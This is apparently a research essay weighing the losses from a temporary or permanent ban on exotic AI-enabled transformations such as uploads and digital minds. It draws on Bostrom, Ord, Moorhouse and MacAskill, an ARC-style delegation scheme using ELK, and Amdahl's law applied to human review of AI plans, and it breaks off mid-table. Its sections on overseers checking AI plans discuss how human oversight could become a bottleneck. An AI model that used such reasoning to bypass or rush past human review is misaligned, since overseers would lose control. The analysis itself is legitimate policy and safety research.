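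Launching immediately then gives people a longer expected life than never launching if the risk of disaster is below 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected life of about 40 years. If the new medicine adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

People can also wait while researchers make the AI safer. Bostrom compares them to a heart patient who can put off a dangerous operation until surgeons improve, but might die before then. If the risk falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best wait is about eight months when the risk starts at 20 per cent and 9.4 years when it starts at 50 per cent. These waits grow to 2.6 and 11.3 years if people care less about the distant future, at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. In many of his later models, which include bursts of safety progress once the AI exists, he favours developing it quickly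 and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

The 97 per cent figure compares superintelligence with no superintelligence, so it doesn't measure what people would lose under the restriction. Restricted AI would still cure diseases. Suppose it could add 20 years to people's lives with no risk, while unrestricted AI offers 1,400 years. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a permanent restriction would shorten expected lives unless the unrestricted AI had about a 96 per cent chance of killing everyone. This conclusion depends on two strong assumptions: that very long life requires exotic medicine, and that the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the fiftieth.

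A temporary restriction looks much better, and better than Bostrom's model suggests. He assumes that people die at a constant rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent, every year, which gives everyone 40 more years on average. With about eight billion people alive, that would be 200 million deaths a year. The actual figure is 63 million, or about 0.8 per cent, because most people are young enough to have a low risk of dying soon. Over a five-year wait, about 12 per cent of people die in the model, but only about 4 per cent would at the actual rate. In the case where Bostrom finds that the best wait before launch is eight months, his equations give more than eight years if the death rate is changed to Jones's 1 per cent and everything else stays the same.

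Bostrom notes that people lose less by waiting if medicine improves. If they became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer launch, and fewer people would die during that wait than would die in ten years at current rates. The same reasoning applies to a temporary restriction, because the more ordinary medicine does to keep people alive, the less they lose by waiting for the medicine it forbids. He also warns that a short pause can become a permanent ban, under which people alive today would lose more.

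Waiting would mainly harm the old and the sick. A healthy 25-year-old can wait five years with little danger, but many 85-year-olds cannot. Bostrom argues that anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should want an earlier launch. This could support exempting dying patients from the restriction if they understand the treatment and ask for it. Some people think that someone who has lived 70 years has had a full life and loses little by dying. Waiting would do much less harm on that view, but Bostrom rejects it.

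### Objections to counting only years of life

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's whole approach reckless. He argues that people care about future generations as well as their own survival, and that most would refuse to risk human extinction for the chance of living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom says explicitly that he considers only existing people, but Häggström does not think this excuses him, because policymakers could still use the results to justify haste.

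In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that people may want "to live in a world which they understand". Such people would benefit from the restriction itself, even if the AI would have been safe without it. Bostrom replied that AI could help by explaining things better and perhaps by improving people's minds, and that most people already rely on devices they don't understand. This answers the worry about exotic methods, but an explanation can't help a man who wants to know whether his uploaded wife is still alive if that question has no answer.

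Another commenter observed that, by the same argument, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. A third objected that Bostrom treats death as the worst outcome, when powerful people with obedient AI might instead keep everyone else in permanent servitude. That risk makes unrestricted AI less attractive, but it doesn't clearly favour the restriction, which would not forbid servitude because the people in it would still be alive and still themselves.

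These objections weaken the case for rushing, but the lost years still matter. Someone who cares about her grandchildren and about being consulted can also want treatment for her own dementia.

### Do the benefits need anything exotic?

All these estimates of loss shrink if ordinary medicine can provide most of the same benefits. People who want AI to remain a tool, doing limited jobs under human direction, often claim that tools could provide most of AI's benefits. That claim is related but different, because a simple tool could help a surgeon perform an exotic operation, and a highly independent AI could design an ordinary pill.

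Many of the benefits people expect from AI would not require transforming the world beyond human concepts. Haggstrom says the central idea of *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is a century of scientific progress in a decade. If AI found in ten years the drugs that human scientists would have found in a hundred, those drugs could be as ordinary as today's. Bostrom's examples include cancer treatments without harsh side effects and the repair of joints and clogged arteries. None of these raises doubt about whether the patient is still the same person. Bostrom also says his argument does not depend on mind uploading.

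Research on ageing supports the same conclusion. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* lists metformin, canagliflozin and low doses of rapamycin among its candidate treatments, and doctors already prescribe all three drugs for other purposes. Scott and colleagues used metformin, a diabetes drug, to estimate what one such treatment might be worth. They took its effects from a study by Wang and colleagues of 41,204 older men with diabetes, and assumed that everyone started taking it at 75. In their estimate, life expectancy at birth rose by 2.9 years. The benefit often matched or exceeded that of eliminating cancer, dementia or heart disease, because the drug seemed to reduce several diseases at once. Avoiding one disease benefits a person more if she also avoids the next.

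This is weak evidence that metformin works. The men all had diabetes, and no large trial had confirmed that the drug slows ageing when Scott and colleagues wrote. They point out that if it helps people without diabetes only a tenth as much, its value falls to about a tenth. But the example shows that an ordinary pill could, in principle, provide much of the gain from slower ageing.

Clinical trials are a more certain obstacle to lowering death rates than the restriction is. Bostrom expects that AI will not lower them quickly, because many new treatments must pass long trials and then take more time to reach people around the world.

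Ordinary medicine is most likely to fall short in treating the brain. A person who lived for 1,400 years would need her brain repaired many times. Bostrom hopes that doctors will cure Alzheimer's disease by regrowing the neurons a patient has lost. The restriction would probably allow this if doctors did it slowly, but a patient in the last stages of the disease might need most of her brain rebuilt at once. Cryonics, which means freezing people until medicine improves, could make waiting less harmful, and Bostrom accepts that progress in it would justify a longer wait. But reviving them might require so much brain repair that it would be exotic too.

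This creates a problem for the delay formula, which counts a patient as lost if only an exotic operation could have saved her. If there is no answer to whether she would be the same person after the operation, there is also no answer to whether it would have saved her. On Parfit's view, she still loses nearly everything that matters without the operation, because its result is about as good as survival. But if survival itself is what matters, it is unclear whether she loses anything by not having it.

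Mistakes by the overseers cause losses that nobody would dispute. Suppose ordinary medicine designed by AI could prevent half of all deaths, the overseers wrongly stop a tenth of it, and each mistake takes five years to correct. The formula gives 63.14 million × 0.5 × 0.1 × 5, or about 16 million deaths that ordinary treatment would have prevented. If the overseers wrongly stopped only 1 per cent, the figure would be about 1.6 million.

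## What would the long-run future lose?

People alive today are a tiny fraction of those who could ever live if humanity survives and settles space. Anyone who thinks future lives matter as much as present ones should therefore look to the distant future for the restriction's largest losses.

### The cost of settling space later

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity loses by settling space later. Stars are already burning with nobody using their energy, so each second of delay costs whatever a fully settled region would have contained in that second. He considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and took it to have about 10^13 stars (a one followed by 13 zeros). A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and 10^17 a second might be enough to simulate a human brain. The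 whole supercluster could then run this many minds at once:

10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay loses 10^38 lives, which is about 10^29 lives a second.

Bostrom also made an estimate for readers who doubt that a person could exist on a computer. If ten billion biological people lived around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 of them, and each second of delay would lose over 10^13 lives, about 10^15 times fewer than in the digital estimate. The gap between the estimates matters more for the restriction than either number, because even the global version would allow biological settlers but block digital ones.

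Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, should care about safety far more than speed, even though these figures seem to call for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically delay settlement only by years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so raising the chance that settlement ever happens by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. People who care mainly about those already alive have to balance safety against speed, since anyone who dies before settlement can't benefit from it.

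*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates how many galaxies become unreachable with each year of delay. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies keep moving beyond the reach of anything we could send, even at the speed of light. A signal sent from Earth today could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years, a region with about 20 billion galaxies. The region's radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the region lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion. Ord puts the annual loss at one part in five billion, or roughly three galaxies.

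| Delay | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |

After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would still be within reach. Three galaxies pass out of reach each year. That is an enormous loss in absolute terms, but Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that only the relative loss matters, and that it gives humanity no reason to rush.

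Ord's work also casts doubt on Bostrom's count of lives lost per second, which assumes that energy wasted today is a serious loss. Stars give off less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light. A civilisation that could turn any reasonable share of ordinary matter into energy would have little need for the starlight emitted before it arrived. It might even choose to wait, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature and the universe is cooling. In 500 billion years, the same energy could in principle support a trillion times as much computation. Ord treats this as an upper limit, because hardware that works at such temperatures may be impossible, and other researchers have questioned the idea. But if digital minds would do best to wait that long anyway, they would lose little from a delay today except the galaxies that drift out of reach.

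All of this depends on the standard model of the universe's expansion. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit on how many galaxies people could eventually reach, and they would lose even less by waiting. If the expansion sped up enough to tear galaxies apart, there would be less time for everything.

### How settlement might work

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that a civilisation could start settling every reachable galaxy with surprisingly little effort. In their plan, machines build a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet. They launch the mined material into orbit around the Sun and turn it into more solar collectors, which beam power back to Mercury to speed up the mining. After 31 years, Mercury has been completely dismantled and a swarm of collectors surrounds the Sun.

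The swarm then powers launchers that fire probes directly at each galaxy. Each probe carries rockets to slow it down on arrival and a 30-gram device that can land on an asteroid, copy itself and build whatever the settlers need. The launches would use at most about six hours of the Sun's energy. If the device had to weigh 500 tonnes, they could take as long as 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic scale. These are estimates of what known physics seems to permit, and they depend on people eventually being able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task.

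The speed of the probes matters far more than the launch date. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach about 4.1 billion bright galaxies, and probes launched at half the speed of light only 116 million. Using the slower probes would lose about 97 per cent of the galaxies, while waiting a million years would lose 0.02 per cent. If the restriction made probes slower, the loss would be huge, but it allows engineering that nobody understands as long as the important questions still have answers. For example, the question of whether Mercury still exists would have an answer even if Mercury were gone.

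The difficulty for a restricted civilisation begins when its probes reach other galaxies. Ord notes that journeys between groups of galaxies last millions of years and would be particularly hard for biological humans, so the obvious settlers are digital. A restricted civilisation might instead send probes that could build habitats and grow biological people on arrival. It could also send probes to claim each galaxy and leave it untouched until people had decided what to build. It would then lose almost no galaxies, even if people took a long time to decide.

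### When is a delay worth it?

Suppose that a good future starting today has value V, that a bad one has value zero, and that the chance of a good one is p. A restriction that lasts T years loses a share r of the value each year but raises the chance of a good future to p + d. It is worth having if

(p + d)(1 − rT)V > pV

When rT is small, this is roughly the same as

d/p > rT

The proportional improvement in the chance of success must be greater than the share of the future lost by waiting. The table uses Ord's figure of one part in five billion for r and assumes p is 50 per cent.

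| Length of restriction | Share of the future lost | Smallest worthwhile rise in the chance of a good future |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 2 billion |
| 100 years | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A century of restriction would therefore be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good future from 50 per cent to 50.000001 per cent. No one can measure a change that small, so in practice the decision depends only on whether the restriction makes a good future more or less likely.

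The restriction could well make a good future less likely. The value of d has to include the dangers the restriction adds as well as those it removes. Suppose each year of waiting carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that humanity would have survived if it had already spread into space. The expected loss from that danger is 50,000 times the loss from receding galaxies. A century-long restriction would still be worthwhile if, before counting this extra danger, it raised the chance of a good future by more than about 0.05 percentage points. The case for waiting would be far weaker if unrestricted rivals settled space in the meantime, because people could then lose nearly all the galaxies.

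### Why a permanent ban is different

The argument for patience works because almost all of the future's value can still be gained after a delay, but a permanent ban loses a fixed share of that value, however long the future lasts. According to the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who use Bostrom's phrase usually mean the value lost if expansion fails or is flawed, although his paper was about the value lost through delay.

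If L is the share of value that only exotic transformations could provide, a permanent restriction is worth having when

(p + d)(1 − L) > p

If L is 10 per cent and p is 50 per cent, the rule has to raise the chance of a good future to about 56 per cent to be worthwhile, which seems possible. If L is 90 per cent, the rule can be worthwhile only if p is below 10 per cent, because p + d cannot exceed 1.

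L could be much closer to 100 per cent than that. According to an EA Forum entry, Bostrom estimates that humanity could eventually produce about 10^35 biological people or 10^58 digital minds. If every life counts equally, a permanent ban on digital people would lose all but one part in 10^23 of what was possible. The 10^35 people still possible would far outnumber the roughly 10^16 that Earth alone could support over the next billion years. But by this count, even someone who thought unrestricted AI had a 99.9 per cent chance of ending in disaster would have to reject the ban. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By that definition, a permanent restriction could itself be an existential catastrophe.

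Even a small chance that a temporary ban becomes permanent matters. If L is close to 100 per cent, the expected loss from a one-in-a-million chance that a 100-year ban never ends is 50 times the loss from the galaxies lost during the century. For the distant future, ensuring that the ban can end therefore matters much more than ending it soon.

### How much could a pleasant future miss?

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that a future in which everyone was healthy, free and happy could still miss nearly all the value it might have had. Their example is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live on Earth or beyond it, do almost anything they like as long as they don't harm others, and have ended war and the destruction of nature. Almost all of this would be possible under a ban on exotic transformations. Most people would be delighted with such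 a future, and they might doubt that we could lose much more through the ban.

They measure a future's value by the gambles people should accept. Extinction scores 0, and the best future humanity could realistically achieve scores 1. A future scores below 0.5 if getting it for certain would be worse than a gamble with a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a wonderful civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would score about one 20-billionth, because there are about 20 billion galaxies to fill.

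Even a very large future would miss most of the value it could have had if it left out the best uses of matter and energy, which Moorhouse and MacAskill expect to be far better than nearly all others, much as a few experiences in a person's life may be far better than the rest. The best use might be a planet that lasts for ages, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If people have no settled concepts for it, the restriction rules it out. One mistake they list is that a free and decent society might ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. They do not discuss the restriction, but it could easily be a ban of this kind.

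In a simple model, one mistake could spoil an otherwise good future. Suppose a future's value is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and that each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average value of the product is 0.5^5, or about 0.03. A rule that held one factor to a tenth of what it would otherwise have been would cut the total by 90 per cent, however well people did on the other four. If the model added the factors instead, a failure in one could remove at most a fifth of the maximum total.

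Many people will reject the idea that value keeps growing with the number of galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that such views can look fanatical, since they imply that a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The obvious alternative is that value has an upper limit. The two reply that if the limit applies to the whole universe, which is probably vast and full of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that its value is still nearly proportional to the resources it uses. If the limit applies only to humanity's contribution, a common-sense utopia can come close to it. But if people count good and bad things separately, with a similar limit on each, one star system's worth of misery in a settled universe could cancel most of the good. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the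 limit avoids this, but then a tiny change in the balance between millions of good and bad galaxies could turn a future as poor as extinction into a near-perfect one.

These replies show only that every way of valuing the future has some strange results, not that a common-sense utopia would be a poor future. A person might reasonably accept an odd conclusion about millions of galaxies rather than gamble with a world she knows to be good. A participant in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* defended views on which humanity should last for ever in something like its present form, calling them "not totally doomed". They also warned that scoring futures as fractions of the best makes good ones sound barren. A future that scores 0.00001 might still be far better than today's world with all its pain removed.

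Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider people who are unsure which moral view is right. They compare a cautious option, with a 90 per cent chance of a common-sense utopia, and a bold one, with a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a terrible world. Which option is better depends on how one puts the moral views on a common scale, and Moorhouse and MacAskill do not settle on a method. The restriction resembles the cautious option, so no single value of L will persuade everyone.

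Their pessimism also gives one reason for the restriction. If most futures miss nearly all the possible value, then p is low even without the rule, and adopting it loses less. The case for the restriction then depends on whether people can use the time to improve their chances. According to the *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill regards doubt about whether anyone can do this as the strongest argument against his approach. He recommends aiming for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. That goal fits a temporary restriction much better than a permanent one.

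### Can people lose something of no definite size?

There is an argument that all these estimates of L are meaningless. The restriction blocks only worlds in which important questions about people or things have no right answer. How good a world is depends on the answers to these questions, such as how many people live there. So the blocked worlds have no definite value, and people lose nothing measurable by forbidding them.

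The argument assumes an idealised restriction, but real overseers would also stop many ordinary projects by mistake, and those projects have a definite value. Many questions about even a correctly blocked world would have clear answers. For example, there could be a clear answer to whether an upload of Anna has proved a theorem or can hold a conversation, even if there is no answer to whether it is Anna.

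On some moral views, but not all, a world's value depends on the unanswerable questions. Someone who cares only about total happiness can ignore how many people share it. She does need to know whether uploads feel anything, but if Chalmers is right, that question may have a definite answer that nobody can confirm. She can treat this like any other uncertainty and estimate probabilities.

On other views, the number of people matters a great deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe "critical-level" views, on which a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive level. Suppose the level is 50 units and each happy year provides one unit. A digital mind runs for 1,000 years, and every ten years technicians shut it down and start an updated copy. If this is one long life, it adds 1,000 − 50 = 950 units. If it is a hundred lives of ten years each, it adds 100 × (10 −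 50) = −4,000 units. Even if everyone knows exactly what the technicians did and that every year was happy, they may be unable to say whether the result is good or bad.

The last step is the weakest, because an amount can be large without being exact. Cities have no precise edges and so no precise populations, but Tokyo definitely has more people than Geneva, because this is true wherever we reasonably draw their boundaries. In the same way, one future is definitely better than another if it is better on every reasonable reading of the words. The argument therefore shows at most that some losses have no exact size, which is no reason to treat them as zero.

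It does pose a problem for *No Easy Eutopia*, which assumes that, for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that some moral views do not meet this condition. If nothing settles whether the digital mind's thousand years are worth 950 or −4,000 units, then that future is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to a modest but ordinary one. The formula for a permanent ban then has no single value for L.

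### Putting a value on uploads

One response is to count only those who qualify as persons under every reasonable definition. Nobody could dispute the resulting figure, but the strictest definition would always determine it. For uploads, the figure may be zero, because some philosophers think that only living things can be conscious. A ban on uploading would then count as no loss, however many uploads it prevented. The rule would also be dangerous if uploads ever existed, because it would give their suffering no weight.

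A range is more informative. Suppose a million people can either live another 50 years each in their own bodies or undergo destructive uploading, after which technicians run ten copies of each person for 1,000 years. Assume every year of a person's life is equally good.

| Reading | Years of life if they upload | Years lost if the restriction forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads are not people | 0 | −50 million (the ban saves 50 million) |
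| All copies of one original are one person | 1 billion | 950 million |
| Each running copy is a separate person | 10 billion | 9.95 billion |

The range includes both gains and losses, so these people cannot learn from it whether they should want the ban. Giving each reading a probability wouldn't help, because if the words really leave the matter open, there is no fact about which reading is correct. They could give one reading more weight than another, but that would be a choice about what to value.

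If technicians instead create ten million new digital people and nobody gives up a body, a ban would lose between zero and 10 billion years of life. As long as the new minds wouldn't suffer or take resources from biological people, forbidding them brings no gain on any reading. By this measure, the case against destroying a living person's brain is stronger than the case against populating a distant galaxy with new digital minds.

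On a cosmic scale, a permanent ban on digital people would lose nothing on the strictest reading of how much digital minds count and nearly everything on the most generous one, so we can't judge the ban from this range. Even if every digital mind counts fully, a temporary ban lasting a century would lose only about one part in 50 million of the future, and it may lose less on stricter readings. A modest improvement in safety would outweigh that loss on every reading.

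People could also leave the question to their successors, who may know more and have thought about it for longer. If the ban is temporary, the distant future loses very little by waiting. This approach assumes that later judgement would be better, and Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, doubt that reflection would bring everyone to the same view. If there are no moral facts, people who start from different values have little reason to agree, and if there are, the truth may be too strange to motivate anyone. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about partial agreement combined with bargaining, in which the people who care most about doing good would trade with everyone else, although threats and extortion could undo the gains.

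If the question is empty in Parfit's sense, later generations would have to decide how to use "person". They might decide badly, especially if they had lived their whole lives under the ban and saw it as natural. Deferral still has an advantage over a permanent ban, because it lets them correct a mistake. It would work best if the ban lapsed unless they regularly renewed it.

### Is this just a preference for the familiar?

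The restriction protects today's concepts, so its supporters may simply prefer what they are used to. Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to check for this bias in *The Reversal Test*. Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity is asked whether it would be good to reduce it. If she thinks both changes would be bad, she should explain why the present amount is best. LessWrong's *Reversal test* gives the example that people who oppose longer lives should either welcome shorter ones or have strong reasons to think the present length is ideal. Bostrom and Ord applied the test to human intelligence and, judging by consequences alone, found a very strong case for enhancing it.

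For the restriction, the quantity might be the number of important questions that lack a clear answer. Mechanical ventilators added one such question. Before ventilators, a patient whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing too, and everyone agreed that she was dead. With a ventilator, doctors could keep her heart beating, and it became unclear whether she was alive. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed a new criterion for death based on the brain, and many countries later adopted some version of it. A strict form of the restriction in 1950 might have blocked the ventilator, yet hardly anyone today would give up ventilators to make the word "alive" clearer. Someone who would not return to that earlier clarity, but who also opposes any more ambiguity, has to explain why the present amount is right.

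Supporters of the restriction have a good answer for the short term. They only need to claim that people can't supervise an AI if they can't tell what its plans would do to them, which could be true even if today's concepts aren't ideal. The limit on ambiguity isn't arbitrary, because it depends on how much overseers can cope with. But that limit would rise as people learned more, so this answer supports a temporary ban and gives little support to a permanent one. Such a limit also works best for quantities that people can adjust smoothly, so it fits poorly with choices such as whether to destroy a brain.

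The philosopher G. A. Cohen's defence of the familiar could justify a more lasting ban. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), he argues that people have a reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even if they could replace it with something somewhat better. Someone who loves an old college or a painting values that particular thing, not merely the amount of value it has, which another object could match. She can oppose changes in either direction without claiming that the present state is the best possible. On this view, people could reasonably refuse to let a superior kind of being replace humanity.

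Cohen accepts that a large enough gain can outweigh this reason. It also doesn't apply to disease or injustice, since neither is valuable. Because it concerns the loss of things that already exist, it gives people a reason to protect human beings, their relationships and the places they love, but much less guidance on what an AI should build from lifeless rock in another galaxy. It therefore supports the local version of the restriction better than the global one. Someone who values untouched galaxies for their own sake could support the global version too, and Moorhouse and MacAskill mention environmentalist views on which most of the reachable universe should remain a nature reserve. But such views would be a reason to forbid ordinary settlement as well as exotic transformations.

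### How close is brain emulation?

The most familiar route to digital people is brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce what it does. As of October 2026 there was no sign that anyone had emulated a human brain, or even a whole mouse brain. Researchers have made more progress in mapping brains. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and in 2025 the MICrONS project published one of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly a million times the volume of the mouse sample.

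A wiring diagram is also only part of what an emulation needs. It doesn't fully record how strongly each connection acts, how each neuron responds to its inputs or how the network changes as the animal learns. Researchers published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a small worm with 302 neurons in 1986, but there is still no generally accepted emulation of the worm. Simulations that don't have to match a particular animal can be much larger. In 2025 a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons, based on general data about mouse brains.

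The hard part of uploading a person is reading a living brain accurately enough to know what to store. Storage itself is unlikely to be the obstacle. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that 100 terabytes would be enough to record the connections in a human brain, and that a gram of diamond, with two kinds of carbon atom serving as ones and zeros, could store that much for everyone in Britain. If accurate scanning remains impossible for decades, a five-year ban on uploading would not delay anyone's upload, although AI that speeds up neuroscience could bring the procedure much closer. A ban on new digital minds that copy nobody's brain could start to matter sooner, because creating them doesn't require a scanner.

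## Does waiting for human judgement become the bottleneck?

People lose little from a temporary ban if they soon learn enough to lift it. But an AI might do in an afternoon what takes a research team a year. If it had to stop and wait for human judgement each time, it could be idle most of the time. How much time it would lose depends on what it has to wait for.

### How the chain of delegation works

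Christiano and colleagues propose a scheme for delegating hard questions to future selves, which builds long-term judgements out of short-term ones. Most people can say which of two versions of tomorrow they would prefer, even though hardly anyone can judge which of two plans will make the world better in a thousand years.

An AI might have to decide whether to lock a woman's front door. It predicts her next 24 hours in each case, and she uses ELK to ask about the two women she might be tomorrow. One has eaten and the other has missed a meal. She would rather trust the one who has eaten with the next decision, so she picks that future self without trying to work out the long-run effects of locking the door. She can pick another person instead if she is about to die or thinks they would decide more wisely.

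The woman she picked then chooses whom to trust the day after, from all the people in all the futures the AI is considering. That person chooses the next, and so on. Each of them can also say how much she likes what is happening in her world. After many steps, the chain reaches someone who has had years to learn and can judge consequences that today's woman could not understand. The AI takes the action it predicts this last person would like best.

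The woman can answer for herself today, but the AI has to predict her choice tomorrow and every choice after that. Nearly all of the chain therefore consists of forecasts that the AI makes before it acts, so nobody has to wait years for the door to be locked.

Christiano and colleagues do not expect an AI to predict in any detail what people in the distant future will think, and they argue that it doesn't need to, because almost anyone in that future would be unhappy to find that people had lost their power and resources. The AI can gather flexible influence and hold it until living people decide how to use it. They accept a future in which AI systems "mostly wait for future humans to figure out what is good" and meanwhile do "the basics" according to people's present moral views.

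Small mistakes at each step could still lead the chain to a bad outcome. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, because what people do today always affects who makes their decisions tomorrow.

### Waiting for goals or waiting for permission

Under ARC's scheme, an AI waits for people to decide what they ultimately want, but not for them to approve each thing it does. It can generate power, cure ordinary diseases and launch probes while people argue about what to build in other galaxies. This work is useful whatever they decide, so it need not be delayed even if the argument lasts a century.

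Waiting for permission is much slower because every plan, however harmless, has to join a queue. The SmartVault avoids this by having a model imitate people's judgements and score the plans. The restriction could work similarly for most plans. If ELK were solved, a program could ask the reporter whether everyone would be alive and well, and approve any plan that got clear answers. People would be needed mainly when it was unclear whether a question had a right answer, since narrow elicitation does not cover that. Under the temporary version of the restriction, plans they judged exotic would wait while other work continued.

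Some steps that give people more options also permanently remove others. Dismantling Mercury to build solar collectors would give people the power to do almost anything they later chose, but they could not restore Mercury. An AI that is supposed to keep their options open would have to ask them before it started. The more often growth requires irreversible steps like this, the more often an AI waiting for people to set its goals will also have to wait for their permission to grow.

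### The arithmetic of a fixed human step

If people take a share h of a project's time, and AI does the rest s times faster than before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, and people spend five of them judging the plan. If AI does the rest 100 times faster (h = 5 per cent, s = 100), the other 95 weeks shrink to 0.95 and the project takes 5.95 weeks, which is about 17 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could not finish in less than five weeks, so the speed-up can never exceed 20 times.

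| Share of time people take | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

Once the AI is 100 times faster, the five weeks of human judgement make up 84 per cent of the project. Making the AI another ten times faster would save less than a week, while halving the time spent on judgement would save two and a half weeks.

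The formula assumes that nothing else can happen while people deliberate. If the AI can prepare the next stage in the meantime, and discard the work if they say no, the project loses less time. The formula also leaves out queues, which can make the wait much longer. Suppose ten reviewers can each judge five plans a week. If the AI submits 60 plans a week, the backlog grows by ten a week, and a plan submitted after a year waits more than ten weeks. If it submits 600 a week, a plan submitted after a year waits 11 years, although a reviewer still spends less than a day judging each one.

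### Why checking might stay expensive

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a reason to expect the human step to stay slow while everything around it speeds up. For each task in the economy, they compare what it costs a machine to do it with what it costs a person to check the result. The cost of automating a task is

c_A = H / (K × (A + P))

where H measures how complex the task is, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is private data. This cost falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of checking is

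c_H = w × t / S

where w is an expert's wage, S is her experience, and t is the time it takes for the truth about the result to come out. A programmer learns about some errors within milliseconds, while an investor in a new company may wait years to find out whether she chose well. More computing power does not lower this cost directly. Hiring better experts may not lower it either. If someone with twice the experience works twice as fast but charges three times as much, each check costs 50 per cent more.

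A firm automates a task when the cost of doing so, c_A, is less than the wage it would otherwise pay. It can afford to check the result when the cost of checking, c_H, is less than what it is willing to spend on safety. As computing gets cheaper, more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Experts may also become scarcer, because junior staff learn by doing the routine work that machines take over. In the model, if automation halves that work and nothing replaces it as training, experience eventually halves too, which doubles the cost of checking at a constant wage.

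Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to use unverified work rather than wait for it to be checked, because a firm that skips the check keeps the profit while other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. The restriction would prevent this for any plan that might be exotic, so firms would have to pay for more checking, wait for it, or drop the plan. These effects of the restriction are an inference from the model.

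The paper presents a theory rather than measurements, and its pessimism follows partly from its definitions. When a machine can carry out a check, for instance by running a test that a program must pass, Catalini and colleagues count the check as machine work, so the only checks left for humans are those machines can't do. They also accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce.

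Catalini and colleagues' equations don't imply a fixed ceiling like the one in Amdahl's law either. If people could always check a tenth of what machines do, checked work would grow a thousandfold when machines did a thousand times more. Checking limits output only if the share that people can check keeps shrinking. They expect it to, because firms can add machines much faster than they can train experts.

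### What happened when programmers got faster

Software is a good place to look for this bottleneck, because AI now writes a lot of code that people are supposed to review. A programmer submits each change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can inspect before it becomes part of the main program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The measure of success was pull requests merged per engineer. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Because developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each one's output after starting with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

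Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, and the company changed how it reviewed code.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
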